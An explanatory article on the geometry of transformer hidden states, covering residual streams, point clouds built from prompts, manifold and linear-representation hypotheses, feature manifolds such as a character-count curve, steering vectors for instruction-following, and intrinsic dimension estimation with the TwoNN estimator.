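# The Geometry of Transformer Representations: Manifolds, Cluster Overlap and Intrinsic Dimension in the Study of Instructions

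## Hidden states as clouds of points

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by turning each item into a list of numbers and repeatedly revising that list. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Each list is a vector, so it marks a point in a space with as many axes as the list has entries, commonly several thousand. A researcher who runs a thousand prompts through the model and keeps one vector from each gets a cloud of a thousand points. Representational geometry is the study of how far such clouds spread, in how many directions, and which points lie close together.

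Instructions suit this kind of study because they change what a model does without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. If the same story gets a different answer when a different question comes before it, the difference must pass through the vectors that the model computes. Researchers need access to those vectors, so most of the evidence comes from models with openly published weights and roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). Their results may not hold for the largest systems.

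### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Every token in the model's vocabulary has a vector of its own, the embedding. From there on the computation is a series of additions, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The network consists of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer adds two updates to the vector at every token position:

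$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention}_i^{l} + \text{feed-forward}_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for position $i$ after layer $l$. Its number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, which is 4,096 in many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because every component takes its input from it and adds its output back.

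The feed-forward update at a position depends on that position alone, so only attention can carry information from one token to another. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel within a layer, computes a weight for the current position $i$ and for each earlier position $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The vectors $q_i$ (the query) and $k_j$ (the key) are linear projections of the hidden states at the two positions, and $d_h$ is their number of coordinates. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then applies another linear map to the hidden states at all these positions, averages the results with these weights, and adds the average to the stream at position $i$. Because later positions contribute nothing, information moves only forwards through the text, and only the last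 token's hidden state can depend on the entire prompt. After the final layer, the readout multiplies that hidden state by a matrix with one column for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax over the resulting scores gives the probabilities for the next token.

Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked models two questions about the same 1,920 short stories: "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" In one story, a doctoral student named Devon has spent five years on his research, and his committee chair slides the marked-up pages across the table. The topic is education and the emotion is sadness. For OPT-2.7B, one of the models, the prompt is the question, followed by the story and then "Answer:".

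Both prompts end with a colon, which starts with the same embedding in each. The words of the story also start with the same embeddings, but they come after the question, so attention can carry information about the question into them from the first layer on, and their hidden states may differ between the prompts. (If the question came after the story, the story's hidden states would be the same in both runs, since tokens cannot attend to later tokens.) The colon's hidden state draws on both the question and the story. By the last layer, it must differ between the two runs if the model is to answer "education" in one and "sadness" in the other. The architecture does not determine how early the colon's two hidden states diverge, or in what direction, so this has to be measured.

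### Building a cloud

A researcher builds a point cloud by choosing a set of prompts, a layer, and one or more token positions. The choice of position deserves the most care because it determines what each point represents.

The most common choice is the last token of many prompts, which gives a last-token cloud. Emily Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, chose it because only the last token can contain information about the whole sequence and only its hidden state is used to predict the next token. They cut 20-token excerpts from three collections of text and grouped them into sets of 10,000. With models of 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, each set yields 32 clouds, one per layer, and each cloud is a table of 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A last-token cloud suits questions about how a model arranges different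 inputs relative to one another, such as whether prompts with the same label lie together.

The stories of Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte give two clouds of last-token states per layer, one for each question, and each story supplies one point in each cloud. The design crosses eight emotions with eight topics and has thirty stories for each combination, so topic cannot explain a grouping by emotion. The 20-token excerpts may break off at any word, so some of the distance between two excerpts may reflect only that one stops at "the" and the other at "river". The story prompts use a fixed template that always ends in the same token, so any difference between two points from the same model must have come in through attention.

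A prompt-level cloud instead contains a point for every token position in a single prompt. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) built one such cloud at each layer for each of 2,244 texts, with 1,024 points per cloud. These clouds show how the tokens within a text spread out. Each prompt gets its own measurement, so a malicious prompt can be compared with a harmless one, but the cloud doesn't show where the model places that prompt relative to others. Viswanathan and colleagues consider their estimates of intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying within the cloud) reliable from about 500 tokens, far more than a one-line instruction contains. Shuffling the tokens of a text lowers the estimate for last-token clouds but raises it for prompt-level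 clouds.

A third option is to average the hidden states over positions. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) does this over all positions in protein and image transformers, so that sequences of different lengths become single points that can be compared. For instructions, a narrower average is more useful. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) averages only over the tokens of the sentence to be classified, leaving out the instruction, and compares the result with the last token of the same prompt. The comparison shows whether an instruction changes how the model processes the content, which alters the sentence average, or only what the model gathers for its answer, which alters only the last token's hidden state. A drawback of averaging is that two sentences with quite different words can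 end up at nearly the same point.

The last option is to follow the model as it writes. Each newly generated token has a hidden state, and at a fixed layer these states form a path. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses such paths to study reasoning in law, science, code and mathematics. Paths suit questions about how a computation unfolds, but differences in their length can distort comparisons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) measured directness, the straight-line distance from the first point to the last divided by the length of the path. Longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons, and harder problems produce longer answers, so harder problems at first seemed to produce less direct paths. After adjusting for length, they found that harder problems produced more direct paths in programming, mathematics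 and logic.

A smaller choice is where within a layer to take the vector. Emily Cheng and colleagues take it after both updates, as do Viswanathan and colleagues. Valeriani and colleagues take it after the first normalisation step of each layer. That step rescales every vector so that, before any learned adjustment, all the points lie on a sphere, and differences in length between hidden states largely disappear. Absolute distances are not comparable between studies that take the vector at different places.

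### What counts as an instruction

The word "instruction" has several meanings in this literature. In the experiments of Kirsanov and colleagues, an instruction is a task description, made up of a line stating that this is a text classification task, a list of the possible categories, and then the sentence to classify. The questions about topic and emotion are instructions of the same kind. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, use the word more narrowly, for a constraint on the output that can be added to almost any request, such as a format, a maximum length or a word to avoid. They note that others use "instruction-following" broadly, for a model's ability to respond to any request that comes without examples.

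Chat products also distinguish system prompts from user requests. A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role or limits throughout, and a user request is what the person types. The transformer receives both in one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each part begins. In all these uses, an instruction is text that tells the model what task to do or how to behave, without worked examples. A worked example of the task inside the prompt is called a demonstration.

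Instruction tuning is a stage of training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text, and developers then train it further on requests paired with suitable responses. Base models can often follow a task description too, and Kirsanov and colleagues studied only base models. Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied both kinds. They gave OPT-2.7B, a base model, a plain question-and-answer layout, and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B the chat format used in their training. When OPT differs from the other two, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the tuning, the layout or the model itself. A result for one sense of "instruction" also does not automatically apply to another. For example, how a base model sorts sentences by sentiment is weak evidence about how a chat model follows a system prompt over a long conversation.

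### Comparing hidden states

The Euclidean distance between two hidden states $x$ and $y$ is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - y_k)^2}$. Their cosine similarity, $x \cdot y / (\|x\|\,\|y\|)$, compares only their directions and runs from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). The points (1, 0) and (3, 0) are a distance of 2 apart but have a cosine similarity of 1. Shifting every point in a cloud by the same amount leaves the distances between points unchanged but can change their cosine similarities a great deal, because cosine similarity depends on where the origin lies.

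Both measures have an advantage over inspecting coordinates one at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes the individual coordinates but preserves distances and angles.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most, in descending order of variance. The first two give the best flat picture of the cloud. Because they are straight, principal components fit a curved cloud poorly. For example, points on a circle need two components, even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate each point.

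A linear probe is a predictor trained to recover some property from a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates. Emily Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, and Gjølbye and colleagues used probes on the final prompt token to predict how hard a problem was. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information in a form that is easy to extract, but not whether later layers use it.

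Finding that out requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another and lets the remaining layers continue. In Devon's case, a researcher would run the prompt with the topic question, stop at some layer, overwrite the colon's hidden state with the one from the emotion question, and see whether the answer changes from "education" to "sadness". Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte include this direct swap as a reference level for their own method, which inserts an estimate of the second hidden state instead. The swap is not equivalent to asking the other question, because the later layers still attend to the earlier tokens, which belong to the topic prompt.

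A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to hidden states to push the output towards some behaviour. Stolfo and colleagues compute it from pairs of prompts, one with the bare request and one with the request plus an instruction, such as an order to answer in a particular data format. They take the hidden states at the last token of each, subtract, and average over $N$ requests:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_{i,l}^{+} - x_{i,l}\right)$$

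The averaging cancels much of what is specific to each request and leaves what the instruction contributes. Stolfo and colleagues then scale the vector and add it at one layer, at every token position. On prompts that did not mention the format, this raised compliance from around 10% to around 30% across four instruction-tuned models. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, the same models complied 60 to 90% of the time. The average difference between two last-token clouds is therefore enough to produce some of the behaviour the instruction asks for. In the two Gemma 2 models on which they tested it, vectors from the instruction-tuned version also worked in the base version, sometimes better than the base version's own. Tuning seems to have left the relevant directions largely in place, at least in those models.

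## What it means to call a representation a manifold

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space if one views a small enough piece of it. The Earth's surface is the usual example: the whole is round, but a map of one town fits on a flat sheet. Stated exactly, a set $M$ of points with $d$ coordinates each is a $k$-dimensional manifold if every point of $M$ has a neighbourhood $U$ in $M$ with a map

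$$\varphi: U \to \Omega \subseteq \mathbb{R}^k$$

that is one-to-one, continuous in both directions, and covers an open region $\Omega$ of $k$-dimensional space. The map is a chart, and its $k$ outputs serve as local coordinates. On a smooth manifold, the inverse of each chart must also be differentiable and allow $k$ independent directions of movement at every point, which rules out corners and spikes. The dimension $k$ must be the same everywhere.

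A circle is a manifold with $k = 1$ and a sphere is one with $k = 2$. The letter X is not a manifold because removing its crossing leaves four pieces, however closely one zooms in, while removing a point from the middle of a short line leaves two. A sheet of paper with a thread hanging from it is not a manifold either, because $k$ would be 2 on the paper and 1 on the thread.

A cloud of 10,000 hidden states is finite, and a finite set strictly has dimension zero, so calling it a manifold must be a claim about a surface that the points lie on or near. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend enough, so the claim has content only if bending is limited. A common measure of bending is the reach, the largest distance $\tau$ such that every location closer than $\tau$ to the surface has just one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, and a tightly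 folded sheet has a small reach.

### Three uses of the word

Researchers who study language models use "manifold" in at least three ways. The broadest is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that the point cloud from all kinds of input lies near one smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the ambient space. Many methods for measuring dimension or distance assume this.

A category manifold is the cloud of representations of all inputs that share a label. At each layer, Fan Cheng and Kriegeskorte's 240 sad stories form one category manifold, and the stories for each of the other seven emotions form another. Researchers call these clouds manifolds by convention, without checking them for charts. They study how large the clouds are and whether flat boundaries can separate them, which manifold capacity also addresses.

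A feature manifold is the curve or surface that hidden states trace as a single variable such as a date, temperature or count changes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study these manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody knows whether real hidden states satisfy the strict definition.

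Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. For example, hidden states could trace a clean curve as the date changes even if the cloud as a whole branches and crosses itself. Representations of eight emotions could form eight compact clouds with no smooth path between them.

### How a branch would show up

The manifold hypothesis can fail a test, because it predicts how the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points spread evenly over a $k$-dimensional manifold, the number within a small radius $r$ of any one of them is roughly

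$$N(r) \approx c\,r^k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log N(r) \approx k \log r + \log c$$

On logarithmic scales the count is a straight line whose slope is the dimension.

Now suppose that the points lie evenly along the three arms of a letter Y, with distances measured along the arms. A point at distance $s$ from the junction has neighbours in two directions up to $r = s$, so $N = 2cr$ and the slope is 1. Beyond that radius, the neighbourhood extends into the other two arms, and the count becomes $c(3r - s)$. The slope jumps from 1 to 1.5 at $r = s$ and then falls back towards 1. A smooth curve produces no such jump at radii below its reach. At the junction itself, the count is $3cr$ and the slope is 1 throughout, so the method detects the branch from nearby points but not from the junction.

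A branch would refute the claim that the cloud is a single manifold, but not the weaker claim that it is a union of several manifolds, which may differ in dimension and may be separate or intersect. The Y, for example, is a union of three line segments. A union is a natural guess for language models, since program code, Chinese prose and legal English may not vary in the same directions. This claim is also much harder to refute, because a union of enough pieces can fit any cloud. To test it, a researcher has to choose the pieces in advance, for instance by language or task, and then check whether the dimension is steady within each.

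### A test on token embeddings

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) turns the slope argument into a statistical test and applies it to the token embeddings of four open models. For each token, the method counts the other tokens within each radius, plots the counts against the radius on logarithmic scales, and tests whether the slope changes, at a significance level of 0.001. A significant change is evidence against a manifold.

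They also tested a looser structure, which they call a fibre bundle. In a fibre bundle, every point of a base surface carries extra directions, like the pile of a carpet. Close to a token, the cloud spreads in both the base and the extra directions, but farther out it continues only along the base. The slope can therefore fall but not rise as the radius grows. A significant rise rejects the fibre bundle as well, so the Y would fail both tests.

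| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject a fibre bundle (smaller / larger radius) | Median local dimension (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

In each model, tests reject the manifold hypothesis at about one token in a thousand. A single sound rejection refutes the claim that the whole set is a manifold with the assumed reach, though the low share suggests that the irregularities are local. Many of these tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Tests also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis at some tokens with more than one role, such as "affect" and "monitor", which would fit the idea that a token with two meanings sits where two regions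 meet.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the tokens do not lie on a manifold because their local dimension varies, whereas a manifold can have only one dimension. In Mistral-7B, the estimates for the middle half of the tokens range from 9 to 220 at the smaller radius. This argument is weaker than the slope test, since local estimates scatter even on a true manifold. For Llemma-7B, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile all equal the ambient dimension of 4,096, which looks more like a limit of the method than a property of the model.

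The slope test depends on the reach, because a change in slope counts as evidence only at radii below it. The researchers estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than they estimated, some of the slope changes may come from sharp bends in a manifold. So the embeddings either do not form a manifold or form one that bends too sharply for methods that assume gentle curvature.

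### Whether later layers behave differently

Embeddings are only the input to the first layer. Later hidden states also carry context, so the clouds in later layers could be smoother.

Robinson and colleagues offer a mathematical argument against counting on this. Let $T$ be the space of single tokens. If $T$ is not a manifold but the space of sequences of $w-1$ tokens is, then the space of sequences of $w$ tokens cannot be one, because it is the product of the two. At best, every other length escapes the problem. A further theorem gives conditions under which typical transformers carry the irregularities into their output. A user must collect $m$ output tokens with

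$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w$$

where $w$ is the context length, $d$ is the dimension of a manifold that encloses the embeddings, and $\ell$ is the ambient dimension. For Mistral-7B, with $d = 48$ and $w = \ell = 4{,}096$, 97 tokens are enough. GPT-2 and Llemma-7B meet the conditions only with the dimension estimates from the larger radius.

These theorems do not rule out the possibility that later layers differ. They concern whole sequences and whole outputs, not the hidden state at one position. "Typical" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, but training might produce an exception. An irregularity can also persist but be too small to matter. The researchers predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

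*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) makes the reply explicitly. It accepts the result for embeddings but proposes that hidden states from layer 1 onward lie on a smooth, connected manifold created by the transformer's processing. Its formal hypothesis contradicts this concession by also placing the embeddings, at layer 0, on a manifold. The evidence comes from six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and about 1,800 hidden states per layer. One estimator gave a peak intrinsic dimension of 19 to 22 in all six models, against ambient dimensions of 768 to 2,048. Local curvature was low. The share of hidden states whose two highest next-token scores differed by less than $\varepsilon$ grew in proportion to $\varepsilon$, as the paper's theory predicts.

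The reply is reasonable, but all of this evidence is compatible with many shapes besides a manifold, so the reply has not so far faced a test that could have shown it wrong. A dimension estimator also returns a number for a branching cloud of points. The arms of a Y have low curvature almost everywhere. Almost any quantity whose values spread smoothly down to zero shows the proportional growth. The pictures of the final layer contain well-separated clusters, which fit a union of manifolds better than a connected surface. Mabrok concedes that the hidden states may form disconnected components, and that a dimension which changes with the size of the neighbourhood would count against a single manifold. Running the slope test on hidden states from a middle layer would be more informative, but the paper does not include that experiment.

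### Directions and curves

For feature manifolds, the rival idea is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction. As Bhalla and colleagues describe it, a hidden state is a weighted sum of a few such directions:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. A linear probe can recover $a_i$, and adding a multiple of $v_i$ to the hidden state changes $a_i$. Stolfo and colleagues' steering vectors are based on the same idea, with an instruction in place of a concept.

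A more general model gives each concept a manifold instead of a direction:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(m_i)$$

The term $m_i$ is a position on the manifold of concept $i$, and the function $f_i$ maps that position into the space of hidden states. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear one. Because the formula is a sum, one hidden state can encode positions on the "day of the week" and "temperature" manifolds at once. This differs from a union of manifolds, where each hidden state lies on one piece of the cloud, or where pieces meet.

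### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a feature manifold in a language model. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied how the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, which makes the task harder. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it does not fit, and the model predicts a line break.

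To break the line correctly, the model needs a running count of characters. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count. The researchers then averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components account for 95% of the variance among these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix, rather than the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the count alone locates a point on it.

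The researchers found the same structure with a sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions they call features. Only a few features are active for any hidden state. Ten of the dictionary's ten million features respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features cover the curve and reproduce it with slight kinks.

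A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with moderate vector lengths and few dimensions. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart, or the highest counts would need extremely long vectors. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The next step of the computation also depends on rotation, and a linear map can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift positions on a line.

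A group of attention heads performs that step. The hidden states at line breaks lie on a second curve, which represents the width of the previous line. In the residual stream the two curves are poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 between a count and a width. After an attention head applies its query and key projections, each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of several heads with different offsets sum to a curve in two dimensions on which each number of remaining characters has a distinct position.

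Near the end of the network, the model combines this number with the length of the word it is about to write. The two quantities vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a computation that begins on a curve can end with a flat boundary between cases where the word fits and cases where it does not. A boundary fitted to averages and applied to real text achieved an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

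Interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer substantially harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" prompt with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in files that record code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, while most of 180 two-character insertions had only a moderate effect.

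### Steering along a curve

If a model represents a variable along a curve, moving a hidden state in a straight line should take it off the curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.2-1B by giving it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (e.g. 533, 460, 689, ...). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly match the distribution. The "beliefs" of the title are the mean and standard deviation that these probabilities imply.

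The researchers collected hidden states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. The hidden states trace one curve as the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another as the standard deviation goes from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Linear probes classified hidden states among nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs farther along the curve. The researchers take this as a sign that the curve bends, but the probe would also fail on a straight line, because a fixed cut-off between 300 and 350 can't separate 400 from 450.

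The steering test gives stronger evidence. To move the model's mean from 300 to 500, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 300 from the average for 700, then added half the difference to the hidden states for 300. The predicted mean rose to 500, but the standard deviation grew far beyond the intended 100. When they instead moved the hidden states along a smooth curve through the averages, the mean rose and the standard deviation stayed close to 100. The straight path leaves the curve and passes through a region where hidden states encode a different distribution. A similar method based on probe directions worked only for means between about 300 and 500. The study covers only numerical prompts, and its main results come from a small base model.

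Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with more ordinary concepts. They moved hidden states from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", and the probabilities of the relevant words changed smoothly. This shows that the model uses these positions. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because a straight path between neighbouring averages stays close to any gentle curve. The two studies share seven authors, so they are not fully independent.

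### When a curve is more than a picture

Plots of principal components easily produce curves. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy model, a ring of vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. Projecting the ring onto the five dimensions that best preserve it makes it ripple, meaning that as two points move apart around the ring, their similarity drops below zero and then rises again. Any variable whose neighbouring values have similar hidden states can therefore look like a curve in a plot, whether or not the model uses it.

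A plot that omits most of the variance may show ripples created by the projection. For the character count, six dimensions hold nearly all the variance among the average hidden states, and the similarities between these averages ripple too, so the ripples are present in the averages themselves. Probes trained to read the count from single tokens were off by about five characters, so individual hidden states form a thick band around the curve through the averages.

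Predicting unseen cases is stronger evidence than a plot. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters, much larger than the models in most studies of this kind. They inserted the names of 188 objects (85 stars, 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They took the hidden state at the last token, kept the top principal components (usually eight), and used linear regression to predict each object's position on a sphere. To test the map, they fitted the regression to 187 objects and predicted the position of the one left out.

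In six of the seven models, the predictions were well above chance. The best predictions explained 65 to 85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The map is therefore real but coarse. The predictions for gpt-oss-120b were not well above chance, although that model can place over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly for their coordinates.

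Other shapes can resemble a sphere closely enough to fit one well, so the researchers tested two. A flat chart of the sky has a seam where the coordinate jumps from one edge to the other, but they found no such jump in the top eight components. A three-dimensional map of space would place more distant stars farther from the centre, but they found no consistent relation between a star's distance and how far from the centre it was represented.

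The design favours a positive result, however, because the researchers started with more varied prompts and kept those that worked best, which were the ones about close neighbours in the night sky. With general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", the map almost vanished from the top eight components, which suggests that a feature manifold can change with the prompt. The study also includes no interventions, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the map does for the models, whose knowledge of the coordinates is far more precise than the map. The positions might only reflect which names tend to appear together in text. In the character-count study, by contrast, researchers identified the attention heads that read the curve and changed the output by moving the representation along it.

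### Whether curvature refutes the linear view

The answer depends on which part of the linear representation hypothesis is meant. The claim that linear maps can read concepts from hidden states holds in all of these studies. Linear probes recover the character count and the mean of a distribution, and a linear regression recovers positions in the sky. Even the sky sphere fits the linear picture fairly well, because a position in the sky has three coordinates, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and each could have its own direction in the model. The surface is curved only because real positions satisfy $x^2 + y^2 + z^2 = 1$.

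The claim that each concept has one direction does not fit how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. A count is a single number that could be represented along a straight line, but the model represents it along a curve in six dimensions. A steering vector that works at one end of such a curve points the wrong way at the other. The model still builds the curve by adding vectors. In the first layer, the output of each important counting head lies almost along a single ray, and the curve appears only when these outputs are summed.

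If so, a tool that searches for directions should find parts of a manifold but may miss the manifold as a whole. One such tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues trained one type of sparse autoencoder on artificial data, and five types, including that one, on hidden states from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked whether an autoencoder represents each manifold with a compact group of directions or with many directions that each respond to a small region of it.

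On artificial data made of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, compact groups of directions appeared when the number of active directions was about right, but they did not appear in the language model. There, reconstructing a manifold took many more directions than it has dimensions, with a good deal of redundancy, which the researchers call dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. No single direction revealed the whole manifold. Directions that belonged to the same manifold could be grouped by how they fired together, but not by the similarity of their angles. A list of separate features from an autoencoder can therefore describe the hidden states accurately without showing that several features belong to one continuous variable.

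These results extend the linear view more than they refute it, since a sum of directions is a special case of a sum of manifolds. However, Sarfati and colleagues found a surface that does not fit even this extended view. The surface represents mean and standard deviation together, and they could not reconstruct it by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation, because the position for one variable depends on the value of the other.

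It is uncertain how far this applies to instructions. A maximum answer length is a number, so the hidden states could trace a curve as the length changes. Adding half of a steering vector might then not produce half of the effect. An instruction to use a particular data format has no obvious intermediate values, and these studies do not show that the hidden states for such instructions lie on a smooth path.

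## Intrinsic dimension and how it is estimated

The intrinsic dimension (ID) of a cloud is the number of independent directions of movement within it. This number is easy to see for a known shape such as a circle. With hidden states, nobody can see the surface or be sure that there is one, so researchers estimate its dimension from the distances between points. They rely on the rule behind Robinson and colleagues' slope test, that the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius raised to the power of the intrinsic dimension. In estimator formulas, $d$ conventionally stands for the intrinsic dimension and $k$ for a number of neighbours.

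### Probability in a shrinking ball

Suppose that the hidden states are random draws from some distribution, and let $P(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a draw lands within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log P(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

If the draws spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the ball around an interior point is a disc, and a draw lands in it with probability $\pi r^2$ when $r$ is small. The fraction equals $2 + \log \pi / \log r$, which approaches 2 slowly as $r$ shrinks and is still only 1.75 at $r = 0.01$. Comparing two radii works better because the constant $\pi$ cancels. Doubling a small radius multiplies the probability by $4 = 2^2$, and the exponent is the dimension. All the estimators below compare distances in this way.

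Because the definition applies to one point at a time, the dimension may differ from place to place, as it does for the sheet of paper with a hanging thread. The definition also concerns the distribution, not the sample, and Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so all prompts of finite length can be listed one after another, and each hidden state that can occur has a probability above zero. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the pointwise dimension is then exactly zero at every layer. A useful ID for hidden states must therefore describe the cloud at the distances between sampled points, rather than in the limit of zero distance.

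### Two neighbours per point

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the TwoNN estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Its derivation assumes that the density of points is constant around each point, at least as far as the second neighbour.

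Under that assumption, once $r_2$ is known, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds some number $x$ exactly when the nearest neighbour lies in a smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so the smaller ball takes up a share $x^{-d}$ of the larger one:

$$\Pr\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

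The distribution of ratios does not depend on density, so it is the same in a crowded region and a sparse region of equal dimension. On a curve, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions.

Write $\mu_i$ for the ratio at point $i$. The formula implies that $\log \mu_i$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is

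$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of points. Take four points with ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.403, so the estimate is 4/0.403, or about 9.9. Now halve the amount by which each ratio exceeds 1, to get 1.025, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.04. The logarithms add up to 0.208 and the estimate rises to about 19.

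This calculation does not use the number of coordinates. A high estimate means that each point's first two neighbours are almost equally far from it. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the estimate, but adding the same amount to every distance would raise it. For example, adding 1 to distances of 1 and 1.1 lowers their ratio from 1.10 to 1.05.

Four points are far too few in practice. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, show that using $N-1$ instead of $N$ in the numerator removes a bias, which would lower the four-point estimate from 9.9 to 7.4. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of $d/\sqrt{N-2}$, which is about 70% of the true dimension for four points but only 1% for 10,000, a common number of prompts in studies of last-token clouds. These percentages cover only random error and are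 valid only if the assumptions hold.

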